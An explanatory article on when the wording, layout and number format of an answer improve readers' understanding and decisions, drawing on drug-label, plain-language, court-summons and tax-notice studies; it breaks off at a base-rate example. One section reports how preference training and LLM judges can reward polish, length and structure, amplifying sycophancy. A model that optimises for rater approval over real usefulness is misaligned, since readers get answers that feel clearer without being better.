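# When the Presentation of an Answer Helps the People Who Read It

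## What is presentation, and when does it cause a better outcome?

The presentation of an answer is its wording, layout, tone and expressed confidence, as distinct from its content, which is the claims, instructions and facts it conveys. Researchers in medicine, readability and risk communication study how much presentation changes what readers understand and do. Developers of AI chatbots now face the same question, because they train and test their models largely on which answers people prefer, and both presentation and content affect those preferences.

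A label on a bottle of painkillers could say, in one sentence, "Take one or two tablets every four hours as needed for pain, not exceeding six tablets in 24 hours." Another could have the heading "For pain" with three lines below it: "Take 1 or 2 tablets," "Wait at least 4 hours before the next dose," and "Stop at 6 tablets in 24 hours." Both labels give the same dose, interval and daily limit, so only the presentation differs. That could matter a good deal, since a patient who reads only the first half of the sentence and takes two tablets every four hours around the clock would take twelve in 24 hours, twice the limit.

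The outcome is what happens to the patient: whether they understand the label, how many tablets they take, and whether they come to harm. A rating is what the patient says when asked which version they prefer or how satisfied they are with the label. A patient may find the three-line label patronising and still use it to take the correct dose.

A change in presentation can also improve one outcome without clearly improving another. *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were randomly given either a redesigned label or a standard one on their real prescriptions. After nine months, 85.9% of the patients with the redesigned label could report correctly how to take all their medicines, compared with 77.4% of the others. Pill counts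 showed no clear gain in whether patients took the medicines as prescribed (33.8% against 28.0%, a gap that chance could easily produce). A better label doesn't change side effects or cost, which can also keep patients from taking their medicines. The nine-month interviews reached only 41% of the English speakers and 65% of the Spanish speakers, so even the gain in understanding is less certain than the size of the trial suggests.

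### The effect of presentation

Write Y(c, p) for the outcome of a reader who receives content c in presentation p. The causal effect of the three-line layout is then the difference between two averages over the same readers:

E[Y(c, three lines)] − E[Y(c, one sentence)]

Each patient reads only one label, so nobody can observe both terms for the same patient. But if a coin toss decides which label each patient receives, this random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the label, and the difference between their results estimates the effect.

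*The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviews 28 studies of drug labels, one of which closely resembles the painkiller example. In that study, researchers gave 87 adults either a standard label or one with separate lines for "Take", "Wait" and "Stop", and asked them to place pills in a tray with a slot for each hour of the day. With the standard label, 31.8% went over the daily limit of six pills, compared with 14.0% with the other label. The estimated effect is about 18 percentage points, though the sample was small. The separate lines did not improve the spacing of doses, since 20.5% of the standard group and 23.3% of the other group left less than four hours between them. So even for one label and one set of readers, the effect of presentation depends on which outcome is measured.

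Without random assignment, comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. Suppose a researcher collects labels from many pharmacies and finds that patients with tidy labels make fewer mistakes. The difference between the groups is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of tidiness on the patients who received tidy labels. The second is any difference that would have existed even if every label had been cluttered. For example, pharmacies that print tidy labels may also check doses more carefully or spend longer talking to patients.

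The same difficulty arises inside a text. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) models a writer who uses one property of language along with others that tend to accompany it, and a reader who perceives them all before responding. Telling pharmacists to write clearly is therefore a different experiment from changing the layout of a finished label, because a pharmacist who tries to be clear may also notice that the daily limit is missing and add it. *Text-Transport* (2023) separates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from the isolated effect of the attribute alone. In its example, the natural effect of optimism includes the effect of the positive emotion that tends to accompany it.

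It is hard to isolate the effect of one feature in existing texts. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that an analyst has to approximate all the other language in the text, and that a poor approximation biases the estimate by leaving out something relevant. Rewriting a label by hand avoids much of this problem, provided the rewriter doesn't change the content.

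### Why polish and quality go together

Well-presented answers are often good answers, and there are three quite different reasons why they might be.

Good presentation and a good outcome may occur together because a capable author produces both. Suppose a careful pharmacist gets the dose right and also lays out the label well, but the layout contributes nothing to the patient's safety. The author's skill is then a confounder, a common cause that makes the two go together although neither causes the other.

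Or the presentation may help the reader understand the content. The patient notices the daily limit because it has its own line, and so stops at six tablets. Understanding is then a mediator, a step through which the layout produces its effect.

Polish may also raise the rating without improving the outcome. For example, patients might like the three-line label and say so, but take the same doses they would have taken with the sentence.

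These are hard to tell apart using surveys and records, because in each case the better-looking labels come with better reports of some kind. An experiment can distinguish them if it keeps the content fixed, assigns the layout at random, and measures both how people dose and how they rate the label.

| Source of the link | Effect of the better layout on dosing | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
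| A capable author produces both | None | None |
| Layout helps the reader take in the content | Fewer errors, if the label is correct | May rise or stay the same |
| Layout only pleases | None | Rises |

The condition in the middle row suggests a further test, in which a misprint changes the limit from six tablets to sixteen. If layout works by helping people take in the content, the clearer label should do more harm than the cluttered one, because more patients will find the wrong number and follow it. If layout only pleases people, both labels should do equal harm. We therefore learn more by testing good and bad presentation on both correct and incorrect answers than by testing it on correct answers alone.

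In practice the explanations overlap. Readers who have learned that careful authors write tidily may rate any tidy label more highly, so past confounding produces a rating effect now. That habit is reasonable as long as tidiness takes care to produce, but much worse when a system can produce it without that care. A null result from a small trial also doesn't settle much, because a trial with 87 participants could easily miss a real but modest benefit.

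### The same information with less work

Layout can help readers even when it adds no information. Larkin and Simon (1987) explained how in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. Two labels can therefore contain the same information even though some inferences are quicker or easier from one of them.

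Larkin and Simon's simplest demonstration is a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the problem as a list of formal sentences, and also with each fact indexed by its location in a diagram. Both versions can be solved with the same laws of physics in the same seven steps. But the facts about any one rope are scattered through the list, and a solver who searches it in order has to examine 138 items to complete the seven steps, 31 of them for the last step alone. In the diagram, the facts needed for each step are in one place or right beside it, so the solver hardly has to search. These figures show that the extra work in the list version is searching, but they come from a model with a simple rule for moving attention rather than from timing human solvers, so they don't measure how much time a diagram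 saves.

Larkin and Simon argue that recognition matters at least as much as search, because a curve or a maximum is obvious in a graph but nearly invisible in a table of the same coordinates. Once the reader has the right facts together, inference depends much less on how those facts are presented.

The painkiller label fits this account fairly well. A patient in pain at eight in the evening, who has had six tablets since morning, needs one fact, the daily limit. The single-sentence version gives it last, after the dose, the interval and the purpose. The three-line version marks it with the word "Stop". This may be why the dosing experiment found fewer patients over the limit but no improvement in spacing, though it did not test that explanation.

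How easy a presentation is to use depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon point out that Serbian and Croatian are nearly identical when spoken, yet readers used to one alphabet struggle with newspapers in the other. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams get little from them. The effect of a presentation is therefore always an average over some group of readers, and it can hide large differences within that group. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, the redesigned label clearly improved correct use among English speakers, but among Spanish speakers the estimated benefit was small and could have been zero. Pill counts showed that patients with limited literacy took their medicines more reliably with the new label, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true benefit could be slight or very large.

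### Where content ends

Presentation cannot always be separated cleanly from content. Changing "twice daily" to "in the morning and at bedtime" may make the instruction plainer, but it also adds information, because it rules out taking one dose at breakfast and another at lunch, which "twice daily" would allow.

Larkin and Simon's definition gives a rough test: an addition counts as presentation if the reader could have worked it out from the original. A line saying that three doses of two tablets use up the daily allowance passes, since anyone can calculate that from the dose and the limit. Adding "at bedtime" fails, because the reader could not have worked out the timing from the original. Definitions added to a simplified text are harder to classify. If a leaflet explains that "hypertension" means high blood pressure, the explanation is only presentation for a nurse, who already knows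 the word, but it is essential new content for a patient who does not.

In one study that Maghroudi and colleagues review, 359 adults correctly interpreted 53% of medicine label instructions given in hourly intervals, 61% of those given as times per day, and 89% of those that named parts of the day. Much of the advantage of naming parts of the day may come from the extra information about when to take the medicine. Another study compared "every 12 hours" with "at 7 am and 7 pm", which adds less information, and found almost no difference in how many of 193 women could describe the dosing correctly (37.5% and 37.1%). The two studies used different medicines and different participants, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Wolf and colleagues' redesigned label combined named times of day with larger type, more white space and a graphic, and they acknowledge they cannot tell which change caused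 the improvement.

The better designs vary content and format separately. *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* varies added context and format as distinct factors, and tests whether the effect of the context depends on the format. Earlier analyses from the same project had found that two one-page formats improved comprehension compared with a more standard medication guide. When a study doesn't separate the factors, its result can be attributed only to the combination. Patients don't need to know which part helped, but anyone who wants to remove the useless part does.

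### How models learn from preferences

Chatbot developers seldom see outcomes, but they can collect people's choices. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one, and thousands of such picks become training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts people's choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a newer alternative, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model.

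The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include the reason for a choice. If people pick the three-line label more often, the reward model can fit their choices by adding a bonus for separate lines, whether the lines helped people take the right dose, accompanied better instructions, or merely looked neat. Choice data alone cannot distinguish these three explanations, which an experiment would separate.

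Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list structure, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of about 0.64 points for structure would produce that figure. Because the structured answers may also have been better in substance, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between exaggeration and choice of rewritten answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Reward models and people agreed most on structure, so the average should not be taken as evidence against lists in particular. Some of the rewrites also changed the content;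 the longer version of an answer about exercise, for example, added a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. The human choices were also only ratings, and nobody tested what the readers had learned.

A small scoring bonus can have a large effect once a developer optimises a model for the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with that weight among the original model's answers. Suppose a chatbot structures half of its answers, structure adds the bonus of 0.64 to an answer's score, and scores otherwise do not differ. With β at 1, the share of structured answers rises to 65.5%, which matches the human preference. With β at 5, it rises to 96%,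 even though people may have preferred structure only for some questions. The shift is largest when the original model varies a good deal in whether it shows the behaviour, and it almost vanishes when the model nearly always or nearly never does.

Selection without further training has a similar effect. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 50% chance of being structured and the answers are otherwise equal, a structured answer already wins 94% of the time when N is 4, whatever the size of the bonus for structure. Optimizing hard for an imperfect score can also make answers worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) credits that finding to Gao and colleagues, and its extension to methods without an explicit reward model to Rafailov and colleagues.

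Evaluation has the same weakness, because developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a widely used test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to it. One version of GPT-4, compared with its own ordinary answers, had a win rate of 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A request for detail adds content as well as words, so this difference does not by itself prove that the judge rewarded padding. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator between the model and the judge's preference and subtract its estimated contribution, which is one of several methods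 that discount style. Whether the subtraction improves the test depends on how the extra length affected readers, which a win rate does not measure.

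## Does plainer wording make readers understand more?

Plainer wording helps readers understand, though for many texts only slightly. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google with roughly ten times as many participants as earlier ones. The researchers collected 31 excerpts on medical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing, and had Google's language model Gemini rewrite each in plainer language. They wrote two multiple-choice questions for each excerpt without seeing the rewrites. They then randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read originals, rewrites or both, always on a subject in which they had no educational background. Only some participants could look back at the text while answering. The participants gave 49,582 answers in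 all.

Among people who could look back, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and readers of the rewrites 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so someone guessing at random would get 20% right on average. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, people knew about 30% of the answers with the originals and about 35% with the rewrites.

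The gain was 14.6 points for medical papers, far larger than for finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) or law (3.5). When readers had to answer the questions without the text in front of them, scores fell by up to about 9 points, but the overall gain stayed at about 4 points. Scores tended to improve most on questions that few people could answer from the original text.

These confidence intervals allow for chance differences between readers but not between texts. The medical result comes from five excerpts and ten questions, so excerpts from another five papers might have given a noticeably different figure. The participants also came from a paid survey platform, where people have a reason to hurry, and Guidroz and colleagues think this probably lowered scores in every group. The gain could be larger or smaller for someone who badly wants to understand a diagnosis, because they would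 make better use of a clear explanation but also work harder at an unclear one.

### What changed in one rewrite

The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs of people with a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The original passage mentions "emphysematous destruction" of lung tissue and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", and ends with a long sentence in which obstructive and restrictive changes leave lung volume unexpectedly preserved but impair gas exchange. The rewrite explains that emphysema damages the air sacs and that fibrosis is scarring. It also splits up the long sentence, explaining that the volume of the lungs stays about the same, which is unusual, but that they cannot exchange gases properly.

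*Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) attributes this gain to the definitions, the splitting of a dense sentence and the clearer relationships between ideas. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test these changes separately, and as the largest of 62, the gain was probably partly luck. The ending answers the question most directly, so its plain words may have mattered more than the definitions. The definitions also gave new information to any reader who had never heard of emphysema.

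The rewrite also changed the meaning in places. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", which suggests that doctors identify it more often. The rewrite says it is "becoming more common", so a patient could reasonably conclude that more people are getting it. The rewrite changed a "lack" of specific treatments to "limited" treatment options, which sounds more hopeful.

Google used a Gemini model to check for such changes. The model split each original into separate claims, checked whether each one appeared in the rewrite, and listed anything the rewrite had added. Each error had a weight, such as 4 for a false addition, 2 for a missing claim and 1 for a loss of specificity. Another Gemini model graded readability from 1 to 10. An automated loop then revised the rewriting model's instructions through 824 rounds to maximize the average readability minus one tenth of the average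 error weight.

Under that rule, each missing claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite that drops four claims but gains one point of readability still scores higher. The researchers picked the final instructions by hand from the best candidates, which may have excluded those that lost the most claims for the sake of readability. Even so, readers did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was chance or distorted information.

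A hospital experiment supports the large medical gain and used a stricter check for omissions. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to rewrite five German documents (an MRI report, a CT report, a surgical report, a pathology report and a discharge summary) for a reading age of 11 to 12 while keeping all the clinical information. They produced ten versions of each document, compared every version with a checklist of the original's findings, diagnoses and procedures, and found nothing missing.

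Stephan and colleagues then randomly gave 576 people without medical training one document in its original or simplified form. Those who finished the test answered 82.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified versions and 62.2% with the originals. For the MRI report alone, the figures were 80.3% and 53.7%. Only 439 people finished, including 79% of those with a simplified document and 73% of the others. If the people who quit were mostly those who found the original too hard, the true benefit is somewhat larger than the difference in scores. But the experiment used only one document of each type, so it can't show how well ChatGPT simplifies discharge summaries in general.

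### Understanding and the feeling of it

The Google participants also rated their confidence in each answer and how easy they had found the questions, on scales from −2 to 2. The rewrites raised confidence by 0.24 and ease by 0.33. Neither rating tracked comprehension closely. Confidence rose clearly in biology and in literature and philosophy, but Guidroz and colleagues do not list these subjects among those where correct answers increased. In aerospace and computing, correct answers increased, but the rise in confidence could have been due to chance. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a gain in confidence is a poor proxy for a gain in comprehension.

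If people choose the version that feels easier, a reward model trained on their choices will score simplified versions higher for both philosophy passages and medical papers, even if simplification helps readers learn more only from the medical papers.

The gap between confidence and comprehension also limits what one can conclude from *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026). Seo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o simplify the manufacturers' explanations of two digital therapeutics, which are treatments delivered as software, one for insomnia and one for nicotine dependence. They ran an experiment on each with 500 Korean adults who had insomnia symptoms or smoked at least five cigarettes a day, and randomly assigned them to read the original or the simplified text. Participants rated their own understanding of the treatment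 from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

| Treatment | Version | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia | Original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine dependence | Simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Nicotine dependence | Original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

Reading the original texts barely changed how well people thought they understood the treatments. The simplified texts improved this more in both experiments. But Seo and colleagues asked no factual questions, and fluent writing can leave people sure of something they have misread. Three psychiatrists had checked the simplified texts for accuracy, so false content probably doesn't explain the gain. The simplified texts also had clearer paragraphs, emphasis on key points and a different tone, while the originals were plain text, so the gain can't be attributed to wording alone.

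### Writing to a formula

Long before language models, officials wanted a cheap way to tell whether the public could understand a document. A readability formula gives an answer without asking any readers. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Do not take more than six tablets in one day" is one sentence with ten words and eleven syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.9 + 12.98 − 15.59, or about 1.3, which means a first grader should be able to read it. Reversing the order of the words doesn't change the grade. Neither does replacing "six" with "ten", although following that instruction could put a patient in hospital.

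The formula still has some use, because long words and long sentences do tend to occur in difficult texts. The Conversation's *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding* reports that the online contracts in one sample required, on average, more than 14 years of education by such measures. Problems arise when a writer has to meet a target score. By 1979, two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents had specified a formula score as the standard, and the armed forces were increasingly doing the same for their manuals.

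The US Navy had good reason to find out whether plainer wording helps readers, since it owned some 25 million pages of technical manuals. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test. They followed the usual advice for plain writing rather than mechanically shortening words and sentences to satisfy the readability formula. One version replaced uncommon words with common ones, another used only simple sentences, and a third did both. Using only simple sentences cut the average sentence length from 21.3 words to 9.8. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade fell from 11.5 to 10.1 with easier words, to 7.3 with shorter sentences, and to 5.5 with both.

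Duffy and U'Ren then gave the passages to Navy recruits in four experiments with different reading tasks.

| Task | Recruits | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| See the questions, read the passage, then answer | 230 | Easier words raised scores from 60.0% to 63.3% |
| Answer with the passage in view, under time pressure | 571 | Easier words raised weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| Fill in every fifth word of the passage | 124 | Both changes together added 1.5 points, which could be chance |
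| Read the passage, then answer unseen questions from memory | 244 | Easier words added about 13 points for weaker readers |

Shortening sentences lowered the text's reading grade the most but produced no clear gain in comprehension in any of the four experiments. In the second experiment, the combined changes took the text from about three grades above the weaker readers' level to about two grades below it, but comprehension barely changed. The only large gain came from using easier words, which lowered the grade the least. Part of that gain may have come from easier questions, because Duffy and U'Ren simplified the words in those too.

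They then compared the eight passages with one another. In the first experiment, recruits tended to score lower on passages with higher grades, with a correlation of −0.70 for the originals and −0.77 for the versions with both changes. Eight passages give only a rough estimate, but the formula did predict which ones people would understand. Lowering a given passage's grade still did little to improve readers' understanding of it.

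One explanation, from Duffy and U'Ren, is that a careful writer uses short words and plain sentences but also organises the material and gives examples. The writer's care is then a confounder of the kind described earlier, and an editor who only shortens the sentences improves the readability score without organising the material better or adding examples. The subject of a passage could also be a confounder, since difficult subjects often need long words.

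Shorter sentences can even make a text harder to follow, as one of their rewritten passages shows. In it, Spanish soldiers creep out of a city at night after a battle. In the original, they might have congratulated themselves on having escaped an attack in the streets. The version with shorter sentences splits this in two, first saying that they might have congratulated themselves and then that they had escaped. The reader has to work out that the escape was the reason. The easier words caused a different problem when the "van" of the army, meaning the troops at the front, became its "look-out".

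Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, found the same fault in published adaptations. They examined each change made to four adult texts when they were adapted for less skilled readers. Splitting complex sentences and replacing words sometimes made the text harder to understand. The adaptations worked best when the adaptor wrote conscientiously and considered the order of ideas and what readers already knew. Davison and Kantor based this judgement on their own close reading and did not test it on the intended audience, but it fits the Navy results well.

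### Contracts and unfinished sentences

Even if shorter sentences don't help in general, some sentences may still be worth splitting, and contracts contain many of these. MIT News' *Objection* reproduces a clause that reduces severance pay if any payment or benefit by the company is subject to excise tax. A 22-word definition of "Total Payments" separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from its verb. Linguists call this center-embedding. The reader has to hold the unfinished sentence in mind while reading the definition. The clearer version finishes the sentence first and puts the definition after it.

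Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English and found unusually large amounts of center-embedding (placing one clause in the middle of another), rare words, passive voice and non-standard capitals in the contracts. In two experiments with 184 people, participants recalled and understood less of excerpts with these features than of versions without them. Center-embedding hurt recall most. Replacing "lessee" and "lessor" with "tenant" and "landlord" also helped. Passive voice and non-standard capitals, which style guides often condemn, did not make the excerpts harder to understand.

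The gain was moderate. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that people without legal training typically recalled about 38% of a legal text and 45% to 50% of the plain version.

Splitting a sentence that has a definition in the middle gives readers less to hold in memory. Duffy and U'Ren's rule split every long sentence, whether or not it was hard to follow, and sometimes removed a useful link between its parts. Both kinds of split would improve a text's score on a readability formula. The difference between them probably explains much of the difference between the results, though nobody seems to have compared them on the same text.

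Memory may explain less of the benefit of easier words. Duffy and U'Ren thought that simplification helped mainly when readers had to organise and remember what they read, because they saw a large gain only in that task. In the Google experiment, the benefit was much the same whether or not people could look back at the text. Duffy and U'Ren allowed an exception for texts with many words that readers don't know. Most people don't know many of the words in a medical paper, and looking back at "parenchyma" doesn't tell them what it means.

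The evidence on contracts doesn't establish how much plainer wording would help readers of an ordinary contract. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objects to an excerpt from the same team's later study of lawyers. The "legalese" version includes the phrase "inter se", which Adams found in only 21 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". He also thinks the "simple" version is still legalese. A comparison like this could overstate the benefit of rewriting if the original is unusually bad, or understate it if the rewrite is mediocre.

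### Readers who already know the subject

Experts can benefit from plain language too. When Martínez and colleagues gave the same task to more than 100 lawyers, the lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain version. An earlier experiment on contracts, *What did I sign?*, found that people with more language experience understood more, but it found no detectable difference between how much plain English helped them and how much it helped others.

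Cohesion, a different kind of clarity, can work against people who know the subject. It is how far a text spells out the links between its ideas. "These tablets contain paracetamol. Do not take them with cold remedies" has low cohesion because the reader has to supply the reason, which a pharmacist can do without thinking but many patients can't. Adding "because many cold remedies also contain paracetamol" raises the cohesion.

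In 1996, Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch gave junior high school students one of four versions of a biology text. The versions differed in how well they connected neighbouring sentences and how well they connected the larger parts of the text. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the more cohesive text, while those who knew more did better with the less cohesive one, at least on tasks that required real understanding, such as drawing an inference. Researchers call this the reverse cohesion effect.

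McNamara and her co-authors argue that gaps in a text benefit knowledgeable readers, who have to recall what they already know to connect the sentences and so link the new material to it. When a text makes every connection, the same readers can skip that effort. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), that "overly explicit writing" annoys people and "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". Readers without the background knowledge can't fill the gaps, however hard they try.

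Later research narrowed the effect to a fairly small group of readers. In an experiment with 143 college students, the less cohesive text helped only less skilled readers who knew the subject well. Skilled readers who knew the subject well did better with the more cohesive text, perhaps because they think actively about a text whether or not it has gaps.

In preliminary analyses, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*) found that prior knowledge strongly affected comprehension, while cohesion had no overall effect. This suggests that cohesion matters much less than what the reader already knows. The original finding could still hold, because gains for some readers and losses for others could cancel out in the average. Connecting words alone may also be too little help for beginners. McNamara concluded from a study of fourth graders that cohesion cues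 without added explanation were unlikely to be enough to help young readers with challenging texts.

The Google experiment can't show whether simplification hurts experts, because it excluded people with a background in the subject. The lung passage gives some reason to think it could. Its rewrite changed "diffuse interstitial fibrosis" to widespread scarring of the lung tissue. That is better for readers who don't know the original words, but it omits which part of the tissue is scarred, a detail that a lung specialist would get from "interstitial".

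## Do layout and the form of numbers change what people decide?

Most experiments on plainer wording tested only comprehension, but a reader can understand a document and still not act on it. Researchers studying two official documents in the United States, a court summons and a tax notice, recorded whether people came to court or claimed the money they were owed.

### A court summons

New York City police officers give people a summons for minor offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. This paper form orders the person to come to court 60 to 90 days later, and the court issues a warrant for their arrest if they don't. In 2015, about 40% of people missed their date. The summons was the only notice they got. It gave a good deal of space to the defendant's height, weight and hair colour, put the court date at the bottom, below the officer's details, and mentioned the warrant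 only on the back.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) redesigned the form with the city, as they describe in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*. The new version has the court date and location at the top, a warning about the warrant in bold type on the front, and a clearer title that labels it a court appearance ticket. The old form already contained the date, place and penalty, so the redesign is close to a pure change of layout, except that the warning would be new to anyone who never turned the old form over.

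Officers carried one pad at a time and switched to the new form between March and August 2016, when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones, so the forms were not assigned at random. The researchers compared people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones, a method called regression discontinuity. It gives a fair estimate if nothing else changes at the switch. That seems likely here, since a new pad gives an officer no reason to stop different people. The two groups had similar offences and records of missing court, and differed slightly only in the proportion of men and women. Most officers switched between May and July, when people miss court most often, but on different dates, so the researchers could allow for the season.

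The new form reduced missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 47%. The estimated reduction was larger for people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods (8 points) than for everyone else (5.7 points), though that difference could be due to chance.

Laboratory experiments help explain the result. In one, 232 people recruited online had to find three facts on either the old or the new form. Those with the new form found the court date and the location faster. They were no faster at finding the alleged offence, which was in the same place on both forms, so the faster times probably didn't come just from the new form being more pleasant to read. In another experiment, 725 New Yorkers imagined receiving one of the forms, did a short unrelated task, and then tried to remember what it contained. Most people forgot the court date within minutes with either form, but 38% recalled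 it with the new form, compared with 19% with the old one. For the location the figures were 46% and 26%, and for the warrant 52% and 41%.

Yet the New Yorkers found the new form no fairer and no less confusing than the old one. Fishbane and colleagues also showed both forms to 301 members of the public, without saying which was new, and asked which would bring more people to court. Only 47% picked the new form. Among 145 prosecutors, defence lawyers and other professionals, 69% did. The public's answers alone would have given the city no reason to replace the old form.

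Layout alone can't stop people from forgetting, so the researchers also tested text messages, this time with random assignment, on about 23,000 people who had given the officer a phone number. Among those who received no texts, 37.9% missed their court date. Three texts in the week before the hearing reduced this by 8 percentage points on average. The reduction was 8.9 points when the texts gave the date, the place and a warning about the warrant, and 6 points when advice to set an alarm and look up directions replaced the warning. The texts changed when people saw the information, so they are better evidence about memory than about layout. But they show that many people who miss court would have come if they had had the date in mind.

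### Unclaimed tax credits

The earned income tax credit is a US government payment, made through the tax system, to people who work for low pay. Many eligible people never claim it. The IRS writes to those who filed a tax return but left the credit out. They only have to sign a worksheet and send it back in a stamped envelope to claim it.

Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, report an experiment with 35,050 Californians who had ignored the first of these letters. The IRS wrote to them again a few months later, and the researchers randomly varied the notice, worksheet and envelope that each person received. One notice was almost the same as the original, with dense text on two sides that repeated the eligibility rules from the worksheet. The simplified notice was printed on one side, with a larger and more readable font, a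 prominent headline and no repetition. The longer worksheet had extra eligibility questions about conditions that the recipients already met, according to their tax records.

Of the people sent the simplified notice and the shorter worksheet, 23% claimed the credit, compared with 14% of those sent the dense notice and the longer worksheet. The experiment also tested these and other changes separately, each against the simplified mailing in a plain envelope.

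| Change to the simplified mailing | What it added | Effect on the share who claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense two-sided notice | Repetition of rules from the worksheet | −6 points |
| Longer worksheet | Questions with a known answer | −4 points |
| Maximum payment in the headline | The amount | +8 points |
| One-page flyer about the credit | Payment schedule, "myths and realities" | −4 points |
| Headline that four in five people claim | What others do | −4 points |
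| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | The promise | No clear effect |
| "Good News for You" on the envelope | A hint about the contents | No clear effect |

The dense notice is the best test of presentation because the information it repeated was already in the same envelope. A longer worksheet also takes more work to complete. The most effective change, printing the maximum payment, altered the content as well. But people did not respond as if they were weighing the amount. Among those with children or other dependants, a headline with a maximum of $3,043 raised claims by 13 percentage points, while headlines with maximums above $5,000 raised them by only about 4 to 6. The figure may have raised claims mainly by making clear that the letter was about money for the reader.

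Adding information sometimes reduced claims. The flyer, which had a graph of the payment schedule and answers to common misunderstandings, reduced them by more than half as much as the dense notice did, perhaps because it gave people one more thing to read before they reached the worksheet.

Bhargava and Manoli then showed the mailings to 2,800 people in an online survey. The dense notice reduced the share who answered a comprehension question correctly by 18 points, and people rated it 6 points more complex on a 100-point scale. They did not rate the longer worksheet as more complex, but those who saw it put their own chance of being eligible 7 points lower. A page of conditions may make readers doubt that they qualify, even if they meet every one. A developer who tested the worksheets by asking people how complicated they looked would not have discovered that the longer one led 4% of recipients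 to miss out on their payment.

Claiming was plainly the right decision for most of these people. The IRS had already checked their eligibility, it rarely refused a claim, and the average payment was $511. Still, three quarters of those who received the simplest mailing did not claim. These people had already passed up two chances to claim, on the tax return and after the first letter, so the mailing could have quite a different effect on people who had never heard of the credit.

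### Percentages and counts

Medical statistics often require readers to work something out, not just notice a fact as with the summons and the tax notice. The form of the numbers can determine whether readers succeed.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

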